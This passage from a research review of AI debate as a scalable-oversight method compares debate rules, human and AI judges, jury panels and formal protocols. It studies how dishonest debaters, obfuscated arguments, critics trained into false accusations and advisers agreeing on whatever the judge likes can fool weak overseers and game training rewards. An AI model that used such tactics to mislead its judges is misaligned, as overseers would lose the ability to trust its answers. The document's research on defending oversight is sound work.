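This rule suits language models better than people, because a program can rerun a model with an earlier part of the transcript. For people, Barnes and colleagues suggest teams of two. One partner leaves the room and later answers the question after reading only the earlier part of the debate. The opposing team wins if it can tell that partner's answer from the answer of the debater who stayed. They had not tested this version.

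The rule can also hurt an honest debater whose answers vary by chance. Barnes and colleagues suggest letting a debater ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show. If an honest model gives a careless answer 10% of the time, its opponent has a 65% chance of getting at least one in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Showing the judge all ten answers would reduce this problem but give the judge more to read.

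The effect of questioning may depend on who asks the questions. Khan and colleagues let human judges question the debaters, and accuracy stayed the same. Elasky and colleagues found no significant benefit in preliminary tests with an AI judge. An opponent who understands the subject may know better than the judge what to ask. But even a well-informed opponent may be unable to find the flaw in a very large argument, a problem Barnes and colleagues were turning to next.

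### Instructions, rubrics and checklists

Changing the judge's instructions is easy, but the judge may not follow them. Khan and colleagues told their AI judges to trust only verified quotations, yet the judges sometimes believed unverified ones. Removing unverified quotations before the judge sees them would be more reliable.

The judge's instructions can also change how useful debate appears. In one pairing, Elasky and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser, by 14.0 points on a measure that gives equal weight to judging right and wrong answers. With a simpler judge prompt, the advantage fell to 7.3 points because the judge did better after consultancy and about the same after debate. About half of debate's apparent advantage therefore depended on the prompt's wording, so researchers should try several prompts before crediting a new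 rule with an improvement.

Barnes and colleagues told their judges to assume that one debater was completely honest. A debater caught in a lie would then lose, and the judge could accept any claim on which both sides agreed. Judging this way is easier than weighing the whole case, and it rewards honesty when one side is honest. But the assumption can fail in training. If a proposer makes an honest mistake and the critic attacks it with an invented quotation, a judge who punishes the lie will accept a wrong answer. Barnes and colleagues had not worked out how the assumption would affect training models.

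Research on courtroom judges helps explain why people might need more than general advice to be careful. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich argue in *Blinking on the Bench* (2007) that judges often rely on snap judgments, which are surprisingly accurate but can lead to errors. They gave judges a three-question test of intuitive versus deliberate thinking. According to the ABA Journal, only 15% got every question right and 31% got every one wrong. Legal experience evidently doesn't guarantee careful reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Legal scholars have suggested scripts and checklists as remedies, but this test doesn't show whether those work.

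For each objection, a checklist could require the debate judge to copy the disputed line, check it, and only then decide whether the objection is valid. A similar requirement helped Zhou's AI judge, which accepted far fewer wrong answers once it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two. But that judge could solve the problems itself, and on harder tasks, checking one disputed line may be more realistic than solving the whole problem.

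A rubric, which lists the qualities a good answer should have, could give judges a similar structure on open-ended tasks. Elasky and colleagues leave rubric-based grading to future work. Debaters trained with a rubric might learn to satisfy the listed items and neglect everything else. For example, rewarding "acknowledging limitations" could lead them to write long lists of trivial caveats.

### A cooperative alternative

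Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, ask two models to work out which of them is right, rather than compete as debaters do under the earlier rules. The models first answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument, identifies the main point of disagreement (the crux), and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue until they agree or have taken five turns. A weaker judge then reads the exchange and answers the question.

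Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 620 disagreements over expert-level questions in which exactly one model was right.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent advisers | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 62.1% |
| Always choosing the stronger adviser | 64.6% |

Choosing between the two advisers at random would have scored 50%, so debate did not usefully help these weak judges decide whom to believe. Disagreement Resolution did better than debate, but slightly worse than always choosing the stronger adviser. That second comparison is somewhat unfair, because a judge may not know which adviser is stronger. Disagreement Resolution did beat the stronger adviser when the advisers were GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking (67.6% against 64.9%), but not when they were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 (56.5% against 64.4%).

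The judge had little influence on the outcome because the advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer almost every time. This protects against some judge biases, but only by relying on the advisers instead. If they agree on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap", the judge is unlikely to notice. On the hardest questions, judges were about 19 points less accurate when GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 worked together than when they gave independent advice. With stronger judges, debate did about 3 to 4 points better than Disagreement Resolution.

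Jiang and colleagues assume the advisers follow instructions and reason reliably, and they didn't train the models with this method. If training rewarded both advisers whenever the judge accepted their shared answer, neither would gain by exposing a persuasive mistake. The advisers could learn to agree on whatever the judge likes, which is the problem debate is supposed to solve.

### How the rules compare

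None of these rules directly removes the effect of emotional or confident language, which still sways recent AI judges. Another model could rewrite both speeches in a neutral tone, but it might change their meaning. Designers can combine several rules, but each added rule makes it harder to tell which ones work.

| Rule | Problem it addresses | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous turns | The second writer can answer the first | Second speakers won more often in sequential debates, perhaps partly for other reasons | Nobody can answer the final round |
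| Swapped order | The judge favours a position on the page | AI judges sometimes change their verdicts when the order changes | Has no effect on biases toward length or style |
| Length limits | Long speeches sway or overwhelm the judge | Critics dominated training without a limit | Can exclude valid explanations |
| Checked quotations | Debaters invent evidence | Quotations made judges more accurate in debates without training | Allows selective quotation |
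| Rebuttal | The judge believes false criticism | Helped in training with a weak judge, but not with a stronger one | Gives the proposer the last word |
| Simultaneous closings | One side has the last word | Not tested in the main training experiments | New claims go unanswered |
| Cross-examination | Debaters change what their claims mean | Informal trials with people | Can punish careless but honest answers |
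| Checklists and rubrics | The judge skips important checks | Writing an answer first helped a judge that could solve the problems | Debaters may learn to satisfy only the listed items |
| Disagreement Resolution | A weak judge can't choose between strong arguments | Beat debate with weak judges, without training | Both advisers may agree on a wrong answer |

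## Who should judge: people, models or panels?

Debate rules can offset some of a judge's errors, but the remaining errors depend on who the judge is. People are slow and expensive. AI models are fast enough to judge every debate in a training run, but they have their own weaknesses. Developers can also combine several judges into a panel. Most of the direct evidence on this choice comes from two 2026 studies, one by Carro and colleagues and one by Elasky and colleagues. Both used debaters that had not learned to exploit the judge.

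### The same claims for people and models

Carro and colleagues wanted claims that most people couldn't check from memory. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as controlled nuclear fusion and exascale computing, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. One statement in each pair was true, and the false one followed from a broader mistaken belief. For example, someone who thinks nobody has achieved controlled fusion is likely to accept that the European reactor JET never sustained a fusion reaction. In fact, JET set a record by producing 59 megajoules of fusion energy.

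Each judge first picked one of two statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the statements in three rounds, with speeches of up to 100 words, and the judge answered again. Comparing the two answers shows what judges learned from the debate, as opposed to what they already knew, and how often they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. The study collected 507 human judgments, one per person, and more than 75,000 from AI judges.

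In all ten topics, the true statement is that the development is real and the false statement is that it isn't, so a judge who became more willing to believe in new technology would score higher without weighing any evidence. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, and no outside experts verified them.

### People became more accurate

Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

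The people who read debates started well below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Part of their improvement may therefore be chance, since people who guess a second time tend to score closer to 50%. The debate group had only 92 people and the consultancy group 80, so the 9-point difference in their final accuracy could easily be chance too.

A second group makes the result more convincing. In the panel experiment, 127 people read a debate and answered alone before discussing it, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0%. That increase wasn't significant by itself after correction for multiple tests (p = .118). But accuracy in the two groups combined rose from about 47% to about 61%, which is much less likely to be due to chance.

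Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit transfers to related questions. Some participants, for example, read a debate about American policy on supersonic passenger flights and then answered a question about an accident in 2000. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% on the new question afterwards. The 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correction, with a 95% interval of 49% to 67%).

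The argument for transfer is that 58.4% is close to the 57.6% that people reached on the question they had read about. But the interval for that difference runs from −15 to +13 points, so the data are consistent with a large loss in transfer as well as with none. Even if transfer did occur, readers might have learned only that supersonic airliners existed, which was enough to answer the second question.

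People who had read a debate were more often right when they were more confident. They were right 61.3% of the time overall, 74.0% when their confidence was at least 75, and 75.0% when it was at least 85. In the detective-story study, however, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, perhaps because those debates gave them little good reason to be confident. Developers would have to check how confidence relates to accuracy on their own task before relying on it.

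### AI judges gained less, and some got worse

The AI judges had far more knowledge of these topics than the people did. Without instructions about what to believe, they produced mixed results.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
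| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Gemma, a small open model, did much worse after reading the debates, and its accuracy fell close to guessing. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after debate, though not quite significantly. It fell slightly more after consultancy (from 84.4% to 76.6%, p = .041).

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. Their human judges lacked it, while most of the AI judges had probably seen the facts in training, so debate could only persuade them to doubt what they knew. They also suggest that debate may work best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not too weak. Sonnet may have been too close to Opus 4.5 in ability to learn much from it, and Gemma too weak to evaluate its arguments. The human judges don't fit this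 pattern neatly, since they presumably knew the least and still benefited. Both explanations are tentative because the study didn't directly vary the gap between judge and debater.

The researchers also tried to give AI judges beliefs by stating in the instructions what the judge thought about each topic. Half the judges received a true belief and half a false one. Among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief, accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after a debate but rose from 11% to 21% after consultancy. Debate always included an argument for the false side, and these judges seem to have used it to defend what they already thought. Irving and Askell had worried in 2019 that people might do the same.

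Other models behaved differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. Some of this variation may come from the instructions, which told the judge both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the assigned view was following the first instruction, so its score is weak evidence of how it would treat its own mistakes.

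### Why panels need members who make different mistakes

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) make the theoretical case for juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. A recursive debate splits a large claim into smaller ones until the judge can settle one of them. As Carro and colleagues describe the argument, systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win such a debate, and a diverse jury might reduce the risk. Voudouris, Witte and Akata call urgently for solutions but leave open how well jurors' confidence should match their accuracy, how diverse a jury needs to be, whether jurors should deliberate, and whether a jury should include both people and models. They predict that a larger jury won't help if its members share a bias.

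An example with invented numbers shows why. Three judges each give the wrong verdict in 30 of 100 debates, and the majority decides.

| How the judges' errors overlap | Debates the panel gets wrong |
|---|---|
| All three err in the same debates | 30 |
| Each errs independently of the others | About 22 |
| No two ever err in the same debate | 0 |

The judges are equally accurate in every row, so individual accuracy doesn't show whether a panel will help. Developers need to know how often the members are wrong together, especially when the panel is used in training. A debater that can fool one judge gains nothing if the other two outvote that judge, but training will reward any tactic that fools two at once. A panel whose errors rarely overlap on ordinary debates may be wrong together much more often on the debates that trained models produce. Voudouris, Witte and Akata regard this worst case,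 rather than average accuracy, as the crucial test.

Models from different developers can still make the same errors. In the experiment on school mathematics, three unrelated judges accepted the same wrong answers. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) found that the effect of jury size depends partly on how strongly the judges' scores correlate. When AI juries rated the completeness of summaries, adding members had no consistent effect. The paper's system did better by selecting judges and weighting their scores separately for each item, but it needs more training data than a fixed jury.

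If a jury averages numerical scores, a single judge that refuses to answer or always gives the same score can distort the result. *RoPoLL* replaces the ordinary average with a robust one that limits the influence of outliers, and proves that it can tolerate up to half the jury being corrupted. It does not protect against a preference for confident language that the whole jury shares, because then no score stands out.

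A single judge can also act as a panel if its verdicts on different parts of the evidence are combined. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* extends the 2018 experiment in which players revealed pixels to a judge. With a fixed judge, a more capable consultant made the judge less accurate, while debate kept its accuracy steady. But debate barely outperformed combining the judge's verdicts on many random selections of pixels. On that task, most of debate's value seems to have come from preventing reward hacking rather than helping the judge solve a harder problem. Comparing debate with one verdict from one judge may therefore overstate debate's benefit.

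### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of panel. They formed the human panels by grouping answers that participants had already given and counting them as votes. With simple majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each person's confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = .028 for both).

Debate accounts for most of these increases. Individual judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so simple voting added about 1 point and confidence-weighted voting about 4. The percentages correspond to 72 groups, so weighting corrected the verdicts of only two more groups than simple voting did. Weighted voting had the highest human accuracy in the study, but its advantage over simple voting is too small to be reliable.

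Discussion didn't significantly improve people's accuracy. Groups of two to four talked for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another condition, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not significant.

No panel method significantly improved AI judges' accuracy between the start of the debate and the final answer. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, simple voting went from 50.5% to 53.8% and weighted voting from 52.5% to 55.3%. Panels of seven were not significantly better than panels of three. The scores are low because the researchers gave one side's belief to two judges out of three, or four out of seven, and in half the panels that majority belief was false. A vote would therefore be right about half the time unless the debate changed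 someone's mind. The experiment tests whether panels can overcome a shared false belief, so it doesn't show how much voting helps when judges make independent errors.

Requiring the AI judges to reach a consensus reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion (p = .022), mostly because panels that began with a correct majority abandoned it. When consensus was optional, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answers about three times as often as judges in the majority.

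Correct minorities also gave way more often than wrong ones. In three-judge panels made of copies of one model, 25.8% of minority judges with a true belief switched to the wrong answer, while 17.7% of those with a false belief switched to the right one. In seven-judge panels, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Carro and colleagues say this may challenge the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A less worrying explanation they offer is that the model may have held to the false beliefs in its instructions more firmly than to the true ones. In the three-judge panels, the difference was not significant after they adjusted for confidence (p = .22).

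The pattern reversed when the panel contained different models. In diverse panels of seven, 11.1% of correct minority judges switched to the majority's answer, compared with 27.8% of wrong ones. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006), although about half of that increase only recovered accuracy they had lost by reading the debate. Diversity looks promising, but the researchers varied the judges' demographic personas as well as their models, so they didn't isolate the effect of using different models. They also didn't test having different models vote independently, which would take less compute than discussion and would avoid pressure from a majority.

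### When criticism helps a weaker AI judge

Elasky and colleagues studied single AI judges on tasks with checkable answers. A proposer solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic running on the same model said whether it agreed and why. A weaker, related model then judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the full problem and solution, so the critic couldn't help by revealing hidden evidence, as debaters do in experiments that hide a story from the judge.

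They measured verdicts with macro-F1, which serves the same purpose as the Matthews correlation coefficient in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. It averages one score for recognising right answers and one for recognising wrong ones:

macro-F1 = ½ × [2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) + 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)]

Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who accepts all of them has an accuracy of 80% but a macro-F1 of only 0.44, because it never rejects a wrong one. Another judge accepts 68 of the 80 right solutions and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Its accuracy is also 80%, but its macro-F1 is 0.71.

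In the original study, debate beat consultancy by about 7 to 16 points of macro-F1 in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no significant difference in the other two. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, which matters for training because accepting a wrong answer rewards a faulty solution. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant to match the computation used by debate didn't close the gap.

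A June 2026 update to *When does debate help a weak judge?* added results on mathematics, where debate beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and task. The update also gives scores for a judge who sees only the solution, and for one who also sees a single critique.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
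| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Mathematics | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Mathematics | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
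| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

For training, the fairest comparison is between debate and a judge that sees only the solution, as in RLAIF. By this measure, debate clearly helped in four combinations rather than five. In mathematics, the gpt-oss judge did as well with the solution alone as with a full debate. Debate appeared to beat consultancy there because the judge did worse after hearing one model defend its own answer.

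A reader of the update objected that macro-F1 might favour debate, because judges agree with the proposer more often after consultancy, and macro-F1 penalises lopsided verdicts even when both judges are guessing. The researchers responded by reporting plain accuracy. All five of debate's gains remained significant, but they were smaller, between 2.5 and 10.9 points.

### A better critic and a judge who checks

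Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of trusting them.

To test the critic's advantage, they compared the verdicts of a judge who saw only the solution with the critic's decisions to agree or disagree. In the three pairings that benefited, the critic had a higher macro-F1 than the judge. In the gpt-oss pairing it did slightly worse, and in the pairing of Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3-4B it was only 0.7 points better. In all five pairings, the debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone wasn't enough for a pairing to benefit.

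The researchers reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge worked through the problem independently. In the pairings that benefited, judges did so in at least 91% of full debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of cases after consultancy but only 31% after a debate. Once a critic had given an opinion, this judge tended to summarise it instead of working through the problem.

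These figures probably make the judges look more independent than they were, because the review covered only verdicts that turned out to be correct. The June update reports that with Qwen3.5-122B as the critic, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. That judge belonged to a pairing that supposedly met both conditions. Critics are more often wrong on hard problems, where judges also struggle, so copying may not explain the whole drop. But the researchers conclude that much of debate's benefit probably comes from judges "rubber stamping" a better critic.

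Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the study can't show whether either would be enough alone. The pairings that benefited also contained the most capable models, which might explain the benefit instead. The judge and the critic always came from the same family, so they may have had the same blind spots. The researchers planned to test judges and critics from different families.

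A judge can safely copy the critic only while the critic is trying to be right. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' study were not trained on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues did train critics this way, against a weakened judge, and those critics constantly made false accusations. Under those conditions, a judge who defers to the critic gives it control of the proposer's reward. A judge used for training should therefore meet a stricter standard than Elasky and colleagues' study required, and still reach the right verdict when the critic is wrong.

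### Choosing a judge in practice

A judge gains from a critic only if the critic is better at the task, but the judge also needs enough skill to check what the critic says. When in doubt, a stronger judge seems the better choice. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), judges did better in debates as their general capability increased, while more capable debaters did not win more often. That result assumes that the debaters oppose each other and don't cooperate to deceive the judge.

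Having people give every verdict would be slow and expensive. Liu and colleagues paid participants $4.50 to judge one debate in a session of about 15 minutes. A training run with 500 updates and 200 debates per update would need 100,000 verdicts, which at that rate would cost $450,000 and take 25,000 hours. Experienced judges could work through several debates in a session, which would lower the cost, but experts would charge much more.

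Human judging may be too slow even for developers who can afford it. Elasky and colleagues note that developers usually collect human labels in advance, so the labels describe what an earlier version of the model wrote. In debate, people might therefore never see the tactics the current debaters have learned. An AI judge can read each debate as the model produces it. Developers could train the AI judge on people's verdicts, as Arnesen, Rein and Michael did, and collect new verdicts as the debaters change, but the AI judge may then learn people's biases too.

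People's time may be best spent on questions where the AI judge is likely to be wrong for reasons that people don't share. Carro and colleagues' results give this some support, because human judges improved on unfamiliar facts while several models got worse. But all except the smallest models still ended up far more accurate than the people. For correct verdicts on these claims, GPT-5.2 would have been a better choice than a human panel.

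Panels multiply the cost of judging, and developers have two other ways to deal with noisy verdicts. They can run more debates, since a model usually learns more from three verdicts on different debates than from three on the same debate. They can also discard verdicts that the judge isn't sure about. Keeping only human verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 would leave 27.6% of them and cost roughly $16 per verdict kept, compared with $13.50 for a panel of three. In Carro and colleagues' data, the confident individuals were right 75% of the time and the best panels 65%. But the confident verdicts probably came from easier debates, so a model trained on them would learn less about the hard ones. Debaters might also learn to make judges feel certain.

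A panel is worth its cost mainly as a defence against bias. Its judges should make different errors and vote without seeing one another's answers. Choosing AI judges therefore requires first comparing their mistakes on the same debates, because three cheap models that make the same mistakes provide no more protection than one.

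## Can a debate be proved safe when the judge is sometimes wrong?

Even a well-chosen panel will make mistakes, so theorists have looked for debate rules that guarantee good outcomes despite them. The guarantees hold only under strong conditions. One proposal tolerates a limited share of wrong judgments, but it requires debaters with unlimited computing power and a known bound on the judge's errors. Later protocols work for debaters with realistic computing limits, but they treat the judge's answers as the truth.

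### Debate as a shortcut through a long computation

The proofs start from a procedure that would give a trustworthy answer if it were run in full, but running it in full would take too long. To check a research report, for example, the procedure might split the report into claims, split each claim into smaller ones, and ask a person to judge each of the smallest claims. A long report could require millions of judgments. Debate is meant to reach the same answer with only a few of these judgments, and the debaters' moves determine which ones.

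Theorists call the person in this model a human oracle. An oracle answers any question without revealing how it reached the answer.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that to decide a debate about a computation with m steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂ m + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. One debater writes out every step, and the other points to a step that it considers wrong. The judge checks only that step. This result assumes all-powerful debaters, because the opponent must always be able to find the faulty step. The outcome of the whole debate also depends on the judge's decision about that one step.

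Since repeating a question doesn't remove bias, a debate with a biased judge has to reach its conclusion through different questions.

### Letting the critic overwrite some answers

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, suggested a way to do this in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (May 2025). Irving considers a procedure that would be safe with a perfect judge but isn't safe with a real one. The proposal assumes that the judge makes few errors, although nobody knows where they are:

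P(the judge is wrong on x) ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from μ

Here μ is a probability distribution over questions, and ε is the largest share of them that the judge gets wrong.

Before the arguments begin, the protocol lets the critic select a set of questions, R, which may make up at most ε of μ. Whenever the debate requires the judge's answer to a question in R, the critic can replace that answer with any other.

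This power lets the critic defeat false claims. Let E be the set of questions on which the judge is wrong. Since E has measure at most ε under μ, the critic can choose R = E and replace every wrong answer with the right one. The debate then runs as if the judge were perfect, so the false claim loses.

The power also makes true claims harder to defend, because a dishonest critic will choose the R that does the most damage. The proposer can win with an argument that survives whichever ε-fraction of answers the critic overwrites. If it has no such argument, an all-powerful critic will find an R that defeats it.

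Suppose, using invented numbers, that μ covers 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so the critic may overwrite ten answers. A proposer that needs every one of 20 particular answers to support its case will lose, because the critic has to change only one of them. Another proposer needs a majority of 101 answers and would have 80 with a perfect judge. Even if the judge's own errors remove ten of these and the critic removes another ten, the remaining 60 are still a majority.

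The protection against false claims works only if the critic knows where the judge errs. Irving's result assumes the critic has unlimited computing power, so it can always work this out. A realistic critic could use only sets of questions it can describe efficiently. Irving expected some guarantee to survive this restriction, but was not confident.

### Which questions should the error rate cover?

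The bound ε has no meaning until someone specifies μ. Irving considers two choices, the questions people normally answer and the questions trained debaters ask, and each causes a problem.

If μ consists of ordinary questions, the judge's error rate on it is plausibly low. But trained debaters may end up asking only strange questions that make up less than a fraction ε of μ. In a normal debate, the judge could be wrong about all of these questions. Under Irving's rule, the critic could overwrite every answer, so no proposer could win.

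If μ is the distribution of questions that trained debaters ask, the critic can overwrite only a small part of the debate. Developers can also observe this distribution by recording debates, whereas they may not know the distribution of ordinary questions. But they would have to assume that the judge is nearly always right on unfamiliar questions, and the questions may change as the debaters learn.

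The rule has a practical problem too. The critic can't write down R, because it would need an entry for every possible question. Irving's solution uses a saved copy of the critic, as cross-examination uses a saved copy of a debater:

1. The debaters receive the main question.
2. The system saves a copy of the critic, which Irving calls Cliff. Given any smaller question, Cliff decides whether the critic may overwrite the judge's answer. Cliff returns to its saved state after each decision, so it can't adapt to the course of the debate.
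3. The system draws questions at random from μ and checks that Cliff selects no more than ε of them. With ε at 1%, Cliff should select about ten or fewer in a sample of 1,000.
4. The debate begins. Both debaters continue from the saved state, so they can predict Cliff's decisions.

This requires Cliff to have worked out a great deal in advance. Irving suggests building Cliff up gradually as the debate moves from claim to claim, but doesn't know how. Different branches of the argument can lead to the same question, so the critic's allowance can't simply be divided among them.

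### Wei Dai's objections

In a comment on the post, the cryptographer Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε. Many of the questions that matter have no known answers, so an experiment can't measure how often people get them wrong.

Irving replied with two partial solutions. Developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by giving a larger or more expert team more time. If they also know μ, they can use those answers to estimate ε. Otherwise, they can raise ε until the protocol becomes too strict for useful work, then lower it slightly, though Irving conceded that this "isn't amazing".

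The first solution can reveal careless mistakes, but not errors that careful experts share. The second shows how much error developers can guard against before useful work stops, which may be less than the judge makes. If useful work stops at an ε of 2% and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, the critic can't correct all the errors. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, added that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or facing manipulation. An error rate measured under calm conditions might therefore understate the rate in a debate.

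Dai also objects that the critic could block every relevant answer. Dai imagines replacing the human judge with a halting oracle, which correctly reports whether any computer program will eventually stop. The debate concerns one program, and μ gives equal weight to all programs. Only a tiny fraction of questions bear on this program, so the critic can overwrite every relevant answer. Even though the oracle never errs, the proposer loses unless it can prove its case without the oracle.

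The same problem arises in the earlier example if μ covers a million questions instead of 1,000. The critic may then overwrite 10,000 answers, including all 101 that the proposer relies on.

Irving's reply addresses only how to set ε. Restricting μ to questions that arise in the current debate could meet the second objection, because the critic couldn't overwrite them all. But that brings back the doubt about how well people answer such questions. Another option would be to make the critic choose R before it sees the main question. The critic couldn't then target the proposer's argument, but it would have to anticipate the judge's errors on every subject.

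### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A critic with limited computing power may fail even when the judge is perfect. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the mistake.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The honest debater uses a standard test to show that the number has smaller factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that no factor lies below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but working out which would mean solving a very hard part of the factoring problem. The honest debater can only insist that the argument has an error somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest debater's proof. Whichever argument the judge examines, nearly every step looks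 correct.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would defeat a real debate, because a judge could learn to distrust it. But they found they could build less obvious versions for all the physics puzzles they studied. A dishonest debater repeatedly adds plausible supporting claims, each with about a 50% chance of being true if the debater's answer is wrong. After enough steps, the argument contains several false claims that are hard to find.

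The judge also has to be more accurate when an argument is obfuscated. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. If the judge checks one random step per debate, it will find the flaw in about one debate out of 1,000, but if it wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, it will raise a false alarm in about 20. In one of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about the smallest claims to favour the right side, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

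They concluded that debate can support two kinds of argument: those short enough to be searched for a flaw, and those that only many flaws could overturn.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) builds on the second kind. In its protocol, the critic only estimates how likely each claim is to be true and doesn't have to find the mistake.

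1. The proposer, which they call the prover, splits its claim into sub-claims.
2. The critic, which they call the estimator, gives a probability that each sub-claim is true.
3. The proposer chooses a sub-claim to continue with and can say that the critic's estimate for it is too high or too low.
4. The next round splits this sub-claim and tests the earlier estimate against the critic's new ones. In the last round, the judge's answer tests the estimate directly.

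In the last round, the proposer's reward is

s × (z − p)

where p is the critic's estimate and z is 1 if the judge says the claim is true and 0 if not. The sign s is +1 if the proposer called the estimate too low and −1 if it called it too high. The critic receives the opposite reward.

Suppose there are ten sub-claims and one is false, but neither debater knows which. The critic estimates a 90% chance that each is true. If the proposer picks one and calls the estimate too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so it averages 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Calling the estimate too high also averages zero. Hiding the flaw from both sides therefore earns the proposer nothing on average in this round. It can still earn an initial reward if its main answer agrees with the critic's first estimate, which gives it a reason to answer correctly.

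Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a critic can always produce estimates that, on average over many questions, the proposer can't distinguish from the truth. The critic needs somewhat more computing power than the proposer, and the amount it needs rises steeply with the number of sub-claims, q. The bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten.

An honest proposer faces a different danger. A dishonest critic could make each estimate slightly wrong, so that no single error costs it much, while the errors together support the wrong conclusion. The protocol prevents this by requiring stable arguments. If each sub-claim has at most a probability δ of being wrong, then

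P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρδ

A low ρ means that small doubts about the sub-claims create only small doubts about the conclusion. If the conclusion requires all q sub-claims to be true, ρ equals q, so long chains of reasoning are unstable. A July 2026 revision corrected this definition because an error in the original had undermined the main theorem.

False claims lose whether or not the argument is stable. A proposer with a correct answer may lose if it can't find at least one stable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, a program that checks proofs, and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

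### Rejecting arguments that are too fragile

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems with simpler rules and a stronger guarantee. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule, such as majority, for how the answers to sub-claims determine the answer to the main claim. Each round then works as follows.

1. The proposer splits the current claim into sub-claims and states which are true.
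2. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in these answers. If the sensitivity exceeds a limit, ρ, the proposer loses immediately.
3. Otherwise, the critic picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that sub-claim.

After d rounds, the judge answers the small question that remains. The proposer wins if its answer matches the judge's.

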